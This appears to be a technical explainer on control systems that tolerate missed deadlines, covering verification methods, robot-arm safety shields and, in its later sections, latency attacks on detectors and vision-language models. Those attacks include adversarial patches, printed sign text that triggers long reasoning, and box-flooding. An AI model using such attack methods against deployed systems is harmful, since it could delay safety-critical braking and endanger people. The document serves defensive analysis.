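The engineer also has to decide what happens in a cycle without a new command. The motors can receive the last command again ("hold") or a command of zero ("zero"). A zero command stops an arm that takes speed commands, but an arm that takes torque commands may sag under its own weight.

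The system also needs a rule for late computations. The processor can abort a late computation and start again in the next cycle, or let it finish and delay the next computation until it does. Letting it finish gives a result based on an old observation. Aborting avoids this but discards the work already done, and if a crowded scene makes a network slow, the next attempt will probably be slow too.

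### A controller that survives three misses

Suppose x is how far a machine is from its target, so it is both the state and the error. In each cycle, x becomes 1.2x + u, where u is the command, and the controller chooses u = −0.7x. If the command is on time (a hit), x becomes 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. If the command is late and the motors receive zero, x becomes 1.2x.

The machine starts with x between −1 and 1, and x must stay between −2 and 2. Three misses in a row multiply x by 1.2³, so its magnitude can reach at most 1.73. A fourth miss could take it to 2.07, past the limit.

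The same argument applies to every later series of misses. A hit after three misses halves x from 1.73 to 0.86, which is back inside the starting range, so the next series of up to three misses also stays below 1.73. If the scheduler guarantees at most three consecutive misses, the machine stays safe indefinitely. With four misses before each hit, x would grow by 3.7% in every round.

Zhu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to nonlinear machines. They look for a set of starting states from which the machine stays safe for K cycles and is back in the set at the end. One version of their method divides the states into a grid, which requires a lot of computation when there are many variables.

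The answer changes if the motors hold the last command instead. The table starts with x = 1 and a hit.

| Misses after the hit | x with zero | x with hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.72 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.86 | −1.68 |
| 4 | 1.04 | −2.72 |

Holding works better for a single miss because the old command still pushes in the right direction. After more misses, the same command pushes the machine past the target. Three misses after a hit leave x within the limit but outside the starting range, and a second round of one hit and three misses takes it to 2.84. With hold, this machine can therefore tolerate only two consecutive misses.

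Letting the computation finish late also worsens control here. Suppose the controller reads x = 1 and its computation finishes two cycles late, with zero commands in the meantime. By then x is 1.44, but the command is still the −0.7 computed for x = 1, which leaves x at 1.03. A command computed from x = 1.44 would have brought it down to 0.72.

### From one variable to a whole machine

Most machines have several state variables, so each met deadline multiplies the state by one matrix and each missed deadline multiplies it by another. The order of the matrices affects the result, and 100 cycles have about 10³⁰ possible patterns of met and missed deadlines. Limiting consecutive misses still leaves far too many patterns to check one by one.

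*Safety Analysis of Embedded Controllers under Implementation Platform Timing Uncertainties* (Hobbs, Ghosh et al., 2022) uses a finite automaton to describe which patterns of deadline hits and misses are allowed. Each location corresponds to a number of consecutive misses. A hit leads back to the first location, and the last location has no edge for another miss. Each edge is labeled with the matrix that updates the system's state in that cycle. This state includes the last command and, if computations may finish late, the old observation that a late computation is using.

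They then ask how far the machine can stray from its ideal trajectory, the one without misses. The deviation is the largest distance between the two trajectories at the same moment. In the example above, three misses at the start leave x at 1.73 instead of the ideal 0.125, so the deviation is 1.60.

The most successful of their three methods calculates an upper limit on this deviation:

1. The program follows every allowed pattern for a small number of cycles, such as 16.
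2. It groups the resulting states by automaton location and draws a box around each group.
3. It starts again from the boxes and continues until it has covered the whole period.

The boxes also contain some states the machine can't reach, so the calculated limit is safe but may be too high. Keeping a separate box for each location preserves the count of recent misses.

Hobbs and colleagues tried this on a model race car that receives a steering command every 20 ms. The car starts 10 cm to one side of its line and steers back to it. If a computation is late, the processor aborts it and the steering command is zero. The car's sideways position must stay within 1 cm of the ideal trajectory.

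| Consecutive misses allowed | Upper limit on growth per cycle | Upper limit on deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.70 cm |
| 2 | 0.959 | 1.69 cm |

Both stability values in the middle column are below 1, so the car returns to its line in either case, but it provably stays within 1 cm only in the first. The second case may also be safe, since 1.69 cm is only an upper limit. A cruder method that ignored the automaton and allowed any matrix in any cycle gave a limit of 887 m.

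The same calculation can compare ways of handling a miss. Hobbs and colleagues tested four systems from 100 starting states each, allowing at most two consecutive misses. Holding the previous command and aborting the late computation gave the lowest limit most often for a model car, an aircraft and an electrical circuit. For an electric steering system, sending a zero command and aborting did slightly better. Letting the computation finish late never gave the lowest limit, although they suspect it might help with machines that are unstable without control.

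### Which misses can the schedule produce?

A limit such as "at most two consecutive misses" allows two out of every three commands to be late, a pattern the real schedule may never produce. In *Checking Scheduling-induced Violations of Control Safety Properties*, Yeolekar, Metta and colleagues therefore model the programs on the processor together with the machine being controlled.

Their tool writes both as logical and arithmetic conditions and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them. The first set of conditions leaves out many scheduling rules, so if the solver finds a run that breaks the safety rule, the tool checks whether that run's schedule is possible. A schedule is impossible if, for example, two programs overlap or the processor sits idle while a program is waiting. In that case, the tool adds a condition that excludes the mistake and searches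 again. It stops when it finds a real violation or proves that none exists within the chosen number of cycles.

For an electrical circuit controlled every 100 ms, this method calculated a bound of 0.15 on the deviation of one voltage over 20 cycles. The method of Hobbs and colleagues, which uses only the number of consecutive misses, gave a bound of 0.2715. The tighter bound took 745 rounds of refinement and 150 seconds.

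In the case studies, the rule for late programs also affected whether the circuit's controller missed deadlines. When late programs could finish, the controller missed some deadlines, and sending zero broke a limit of 0.1 on the voltage deviation. When the processor aborted late programs, the controller missed none, because aborting other programs left it enough time to finish.

The method requires the shortest and longest execution times of every program. It also assumes that there is a single processor core and that programs run to completion once started. Yeolekar and colleagues leave interruptible programs and machines with several processors to future work.

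### Testing a sample of the patterns

Ghosh and colleagues sample the patterns instead of checking all of them. Their program first estimates a limit on the deviation from a few random patterns, then draws many more. If one exceeds the limit, the program raises the limit above that value and begins a new round. If none does, it keeps the limit.

The number of samples needed depends only on the guarantee the engineer wants, not on the length of each run. Let c be the minimum share of patterns that should stay within the limit, and α the accepted probability that the true share is below c. Before the test, the method assumes that every possible share is equally likely. If K samples all stay within the limit, the probability that the true share is below c is c^(K+1), so K must be large enough to make this at most α. For c = 99% and α = 2.39 in a million, about 1,290 samples are enough.

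The table compares sampling with a method based on reachable sets, similar to that of Hobbs and colleagues. The car and the steering system may miss three deadlines in a row, while the unstable system may miss only one.

| System and rule for misses | Sampling | Reachable sets |
|---|---|---|
| Electric steering, hold and finish late | 4.57 in 1.8 s | 8.88 in 178 s |
| Model car, hold and abort | 10.42 in 1.8 s | 10.43 in 171 s |
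| Model car, hold and finish late | 18.53 in 3.1 s | No result in an hour |
| Unstable system, zero and abort | 14.97 in 2.5 s | No result in an hour |

Sampling took between 1.5 and 3.1 seconds across all the systems and rules that Ghosh and colleagues tested. The reachable-set method was slightly faster in the easiest cases, at about one second, but much slower in the hardest. Where both methods gave a result, the value from sampling was no higher, but it is not necessarily a better limit because it can lie below the true maximum.

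The guarantee is weaker partly because up to 1% of patterns may exceed the limit. Each run in these experiments lasts 150 cycles, or three seconds for the car. An hour contains 1,200 runs, so a 99% guarantee permits 12 violations per hour. Raising c to 99.99% would permit about one every eight hours and require a hundred times as many samples.

Second, the method assumes that every allowed pattern is equally likely. Suppose the constraint allows a machine to miss its first ten deadlines in a row, and the machine becomes unsafe only if this happens. Only about one pattern in 2,000 begins that way, so a test with 1,290 samples has roughly an even chance of never drawing such a pattern. On a real computer, an overload that causes one miss will often cause the next few as well, and an attacker would choose the worst pattern. Ghosh and colleagues note that their method works with any distribution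 that a program can sample from, but someone would have to measure the real distribution.

Sampling can still help in the search for an exact guarantee. Xu and colleagues consider five car controllers on a processor that can run only two in each 20 ms cycle, so misses are certain. They use sampling to find patterns that each controller seems to tolerate, combine these into one fixed schedule, and then calculate the exact trajectories under that schedule. The whole process took 13.5 seconds. A version without sampling failed after 748 seconds at one setting and succeeded after 5,328 seconds at a more precise one.

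The paper reports that the resulting schedule passed the exact check, but its results table lists a deviation of 0.157 for a DC motor whose permitted deviation is 0.1. Either this number is wrong or the schedule is unsafe for the motor.

### What about learned components?

Xu and colleagues extend the idea of measuring deviation to neural networks that estimate the machine's state. In one design, a small network on a model car takes 20 ms and has an average error of 42.5%. A larger one on a remote computer has an error of 21.1% but takes 100 ms, plus another 100 ms for the connection. The car acts on the small network's estimate first and includes the large network's when it arrives.

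In 500 simulated runs per strategy, combining the remote and onboard networks gave an average tracking error of 27.4, compared with 41.0 for the remote network alone and 113.6 for the onboard network alone. When the delay was short enough, the remote network alone did better than the combination.

A second design divides a limited memory budget among three networks, which estimate the track's width, the car's sideways position and its heading. The car's motion is most sensitive to two of these estimates, one of which is the width. Giving the largest network to the width estimate kept the average deviation at 0.063 with 240 kB in total, while a poor division of 408 kB gave 0.069.

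These results assume that the networks only estimate the state and that a conventional controller chooses the action. The two-network design also requires a linear machine, a linear controller, and delays that are both known and constant, so it doesn't cover late or missing answers. A vision-language-action model chooses the actions itself, and no fixed matrix describes what it does in a cycle.

### No misses, or a few?

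A controller's computation might normally take less than 20 ms but occasionally take 60 ms. To rule out misses on the same computer, the engineer has to set the control step to 60 ms. If each command takes effect at the end of its cycle, the reaction time is then up to 120 ms. With a 20 ms step and late computations allowed to finish, the reaction time is normally at most 40 ms and reaches 120 ms only when two slow computations occur in a row. Tolerating misses therefore makes the machine react much faster most of the time without increasing the longest reaction time.

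Allowing some missed deadlines can also save hardware. According to Zhu and colleagues, a scheduler designed for weakly hard constraints could schedule up to 56% more sets of programs on one processor than earlier methods. Engineers can also use the time they gain to check for hardware errors or attacks.

But if a rule has to hold every time, only the longest reaction time matters, and tolerating missed deadlines doesn't shorten it. Ruling out misses also keeps the proof simple. For example, the car-following proof of Prebet and colleagues applies unchanged as long as the network produces a decision at least once every T seconds. Most of the methods in this section, by contrast, need a linear model of both machine and controller. And if crowded scenes slow the network down, misses will be most frequent when people are nearby.

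Limiting the number of missed deadlines doesn't remove the need to limit computation time either. A computation that hangs for 200 ms misses ten 20 ms deadlines in a row, so guaranteeing at most two consecutive misses requires an upper limit on computation time, just as the theorem of De Wulf and colleagues requires one on loop time. The limit can be longer than one cycle, but someone still has to establish or enforce it.

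A simple timer can enforce a limit on how many checks in a row the robot arm's shield misses. Suppose the shield checks for people every 20 ms and each result is ready at the end of its cycle. If a person enters just after one check begins, the brake command follows up to 40 ms later. If the sensor and motors add another 20 ms, the total delay is up to 60 ms. The arm has to begin braking within 100 ms, which leaves 40 ms, enough time for two missed checks in a row.

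The timer counts consecutive misses and applies the brakes at the third, at most 80 ms after the person enters. The other delays bring the total to 100 ms. The guarantee now depends on the timer, the sensor and the brakes, and no longer on how long a check takes. If three misses in a row are common, the arm will often stop unnecessarily. With the 66 ms of camera and motor delay that Wu and colleagues measured, braking would begin after 106 ms even without a miss, so the shield would need a faster sensor or a shorter cycle to tolerate any misses.

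## Can an attacker make a controller late?

The long computations discussed so far have been accidental, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately. In a latency attack, the attacker gives a model an input that makes it do far more work than usual, so its answer comes late even if it is correct. *ChronoPatch* (2026) presents such an attack on vision-language models and describes the aim as raising resource use rather than degrading accuracy. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), Gu, Gao and colleagues survey the field and ask when a slower model makes the system around it fail.

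### Where the extra work comes from

To make a controller late, an attacker needs a processing stage whose workload depends on the content of the input, and object detectors have one. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each object, and a filter compares the boxes and keeps the best one. A manipulated input can make the detector propose boxes all over the scene, which gives the filter much more to compare. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CP-FREEZER* on software for cars that share sensor data by radio. Their attacker controls one car and knows the software in the others. In one system, the attack raised the average number of boxes from 44 to 1,236. If a filter compares every box with every other, this 28-fold increase means almost 800 times as many comparisons.

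Networks with adaptive depth save time by stopping early once their confidence is high enough. An input that keeps their confidence low makes them run every layer. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on a network that ran its first layers on a small device and the rest in the cloud. The attack sent nearly all pictures to the cloud, which raised the average latency to about 11 ms. This was 22 times the normal latency for one set of pictures but only 1.5 times for another, because the network stopped early on fewer pictures in the second set even without the attack.

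Language models generate answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so longer answers take longer. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) added text to road pictures, which made models deliberate at length before choosing a driving action. In one example, a picture with random text led to a 115-token answer in 8.2 seconds, while the same picture with the attack text led to a 714-token answer in 47.7 seconds.

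Policies like π0.5 give an attacker less to exploit, because they generate a fixed number of actions in a fixed number of refinement steps. Most of the attacks on vision-language-action models in the survey freeze the robot or cause wrong actions, and have not been shown to slow the model down. Components around the policy, such as a person detector or a language model that plans the task, are more exposed.

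### When does a slower model make the system fail?

An attack usually slows only one stage of a system. Let L be the system's normal reaction time, f the stage's share of it, A the factor by which the attack slows the stage, and D the deadline. If the stages run one after another, the system misses its deadline only if

A > 1 + (D/L − 1)/f

The robot arm's shield in the previous section reacts within 60 ms, which covers two 20 ms checks and 20 ms for the sensor and motors. Suppose each check starts as soon as the last one ends and spends 4 ms filtering boxes, so filtering takes 8 ms of the 60. The arm has to begin braking within 100 ms, so the threshold is 1 + (100/60 − 1)/(8/60) = 6, and the shield is late if the attack makes filtering more than six times slower.

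The formula covers the stage's share of the critical path (the chain of steps that the deadline depends on) and the slack (the time to spare). Gu and colleagues add four more conditions. The table gives examples from their survey and applies each condition to the arm.

| Condition | Example from the survey | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the critical path | The SlowTrack attack slowed a car's object tracking 454-fold but its whole camera system only 28-fold | A policy that runs 100 times slower does not delay a separate shield |
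| Slack | One attack slowed a system by up to 47% without causing it to miss a 33 ms deadline; a stronger version made it miss every one | The shield has 40 ms to spare |
| Existing caps | Some detectors limit the number of boxes so tightly that filtering on a graphics processor can't take even 100 ms | If a cap keeps filtering to four times its normal duration, the longest reaction time is 84 ms |
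| Accumulation over cycles | SlowTrack made a tracker's list grow from about 20 objects to 1,678 | If pictures arrive every 20 ms and wait in a queue, checks that take 30 ms fall further behind each time, and the fifth result can be too late |
| Shared hardware | An attack doubled the demand on a shared server, and the slowest responses to other users took 2 to 13 times as long | A policy call that occupies a shared processor for 100 ms uses up the whole limit |
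| Fallback for a late result | Under SlowTrack, about 95% of simulated drives ended in a crash | If the arm repeats its last command, it may hit the person; if a timer applies the brakes early enough, it stops in time |

### Delays that use up the driver's time

*VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) attacks video-language models that watch the road and answer whether the driver needs to take over. The attacker knows the model and inserts a small patch into a corner of every video frame. On one set of driving videos, Qwen3-VL's average answer grew from 2 tokens to 395, and its latency rose from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds. That is an almost 100-fold increase in latency. The paper calls it 15-fold, but 15 is the number of seconds added.

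To judge the danger, Tang and colleagues start from the 2.72 seconds that a driver needs to regain control. The model may use only what remains of the total permitted delay. The simulated system handles one request at a time, so a slow answer also delays the next one. If r is the time a request takes by itself and p is the interval between requests, the cumulative delay c of request n is

cₙ = rₙ + max(0, cₙ₋₁ − p)

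They count a safety violation when this delay leaves the driver less than 2.72 seconds. For example, if the total permitted delay is 10 seconds, the model has 7.28 seconds. If a request arrives every 2 seconds and takes 3 seconds to answer, the first six answers are delayed by 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 seconds. The sixth comes too late, even though each request takes less than half the permitted time to answer. An answer that takes 15.57 seconds exceeds the limit on its own.

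### Physical tests and simulations

| Study | Result | How it was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Up to 7 times slower | Text added digitally to 3,000 road pictures |
| Han and colleagues | 2.0 to 4.7 times slower | Printed sign in an office, seen by a live camera on a small robot vehicle |
| Wang and colleagues | Over 3 seconds per frame | Driving data from a simulator, timed on the graphics processor of a test vehicle |
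| Tang and colleagues | Cumulative delay cuts into takeover time | Digital patch in a simulated video stream |
| SlowPerception, from the survey | Average delay of 2.5 seconds; 97% collision rate | Delay from a physical projector test, collisions in a simulator |

The printed sign shows that an attack can work with a real camera and real lighting, but the scene was static and no action depended on the answer. Wang and colleagues count a frame as dangerous if it takes more than 1.5 seconds to process. Every frame exceeded that limit on the test vehicle's processor, but no car had to brake. Gu and colleagues list no full on-road test among the perception attacks they compare.

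An independent evaluation of four published attacks on box filtering found that they did not transfer to other versions or sizes of the same detector. An attacker would therefore have to know exactly which model a machine runs.

### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

An accuracy test can miss a latency attack, because the attack can slow a model without changing its answers. Some latency attacks also reduce accuracy. SlowTrack, for example, lowered a standard tracking score from 57 to 1. But looking for such drops is not a reliable way to detect latency attacks.

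Average latency does not reveal rare delays. If one video in a thousand took Qwen3-VL 15.57 seconds and the others took 0.16 seconds, the average would be only about 0.18 seconds. The longest time in a large test is also weak evidence if all the test inputs are ordinary, because an attacker searches for unusual ones. For the same reason, Gu and colleagues warn that a worst-case execution time derived from ordinary inputs is unsafe once an attacker can influence the workload.

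Testing latency and accuracy separately can miss a danger that appears only when both get worse together. In *When Delay Meets Drift*, Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) ran π0.5 in 4,000 simulated episodes with different delays and camera positions. They counted a safety violation if the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons of force.

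| Camera position | Violations without delay | Violations with 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Rotated by 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% |

The delay alone adds 3.5 percentage points and the camera shift alone adds 17. The combined rate is 58.5%, compared with the 25% expected if the effects added up. Liu and Thapa Magar explain that each problem uses up part of the safety margin and that harm occurs only when none is left. A latency test with the normal camera position would have made the delay look almost harmless.

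The study did not test an attack, but a 400 ms delay is realistic. One π0.5 call took 221 ms on the study's consumer graphics processor, so an attack could cause that delay without doubling the inference time.

### Limiting the work a stage accepts

The most direct defence is a work budget, which limits how much a slow stage has to process. The limit has to apply before that stage begins. One widely used detection program reports at most 300 objects by default. Lowering this limit to 10 cut the number of boxes reported under four attacks from 152–300 to 6–8. But the program applies the limit after filtering, so the filter still has to process all the boxes. Limiting the output does reduce the work for later stages, such as a tracker, although false objects can still accumulate in the tracker's list over time.

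Limiting the length of generated text also limits the computation, because each token takes one step, but the limit must be low enough to meet the deadline. The attack on Qwen3-VL succeeded despite a 512-token limit, which allows about 20 seconds of generation. The driver-takeover question needs only a yes or no, and at the measured speed a ten-token limit would keep the answer to about half a second.

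TrackShield, a defence described in the survey, limits how many objects enter the tracker's comparison step. Under the SlowTrack attack, this limit reduced tracking time from 140 to 13 ms. Removing likely false objects as well reduced it to 6 ms, compared with 3 ms without an attack. The defence took about 1 ms per frame. It does not protect earlier stages. In a test with another tracker, a step before the limit took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking.

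The main drawback of a work budget is that crowded scenes can exceed it without any attack. At TrackShield's most aggressive setting, the tracking score on ordinary videos fell from 57 to 15. A different limit, placed between detector and tracker, let through only 42% of ordinary detections in one configuration. If the robot arm's shield discarded the box around a real person, the arm might not stop. The shield should therefore treat an exceeded limit as a failed check and stop the arm, but then a crowd or an attacker can halt production.

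A tight token limit also reduces accuracy when a question requires reasoning. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) simulated a robot that uses a language model to interpret signs about closed corridors. The robot entered a closed corridor in 25% of missions when the model answered immediately, and in 1% when the model could reason for as long as it needed.

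### Timeouts with a safe fallback

Iqbal's robot can give its model longer to reason because it brakes at a deadline if no new plan is ready. On the robot's small onboard computer, an answer can take most of a minute. Meanwhile, the robot follows its old plan, and a program calculates the latest moment it could start braking and still stay clear of walls and pedestrians. If no new plan has passed the same safety check by then, the robot brakes. This works however long the model takes, but the calculation assumes that pedestrians move like those in the data used to set its margins.

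The robot never hit a wall or a pedestrian while moving. But the simulated pedestrians never gave way, and they walked into the stopped robot in 23% of the missions that replayed recorded answers and 32% of those where the model ran live on the onboard computer. Stopping is therefore not always a safe fallback, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a similar danger.

An attacker can also use a timeout to stop the machine repeatedly. Waiting until the last safe moment to brake makes ordinary delays less disruptive. In one setting, it led to 64% fewer late arrivals than braking whenever the model started to reason.

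Han and colleagues suggest switching to a smaller model or a short answer when time runs out, though this may cut off useful reasoning. They also propose a monitor that detects an attack from the start of the answer. In their tests, generating the first 32 tokens took 2.5 to 3 seconds. That may be soon enough to spare a planner most of a long delay, but it is far too late for the robot arm.

### Keeping the safety path separate

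A timeout works only if the program that enforces it can run on time. In Iqbal's measurements, image processing on the same onboard computer slowed the language model from 10.0 to 5.9 tokens per second. A language model can also delay motor control. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) simulated the two on a shared chip. Even with faster memory, motor control missed 72% of its deadlines because long model computations occupied the chip.

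The arm's shield should therefore have its own processor, or at least reserved processor time that no other program can use. A separate processor requires extra hardware and power, and a small one may only be able to run a less accurate detector. It also doesn't protect the shield from a manipulated scene in front of its own camera, so the shield still needs a work budget and a timer.

An engineer could also use a conventional laser scanner instead of a neural network in the safety path. This prevents the attacks on neural networks described here, but it can slow production, as it did in Bricher and Müller's experiment.
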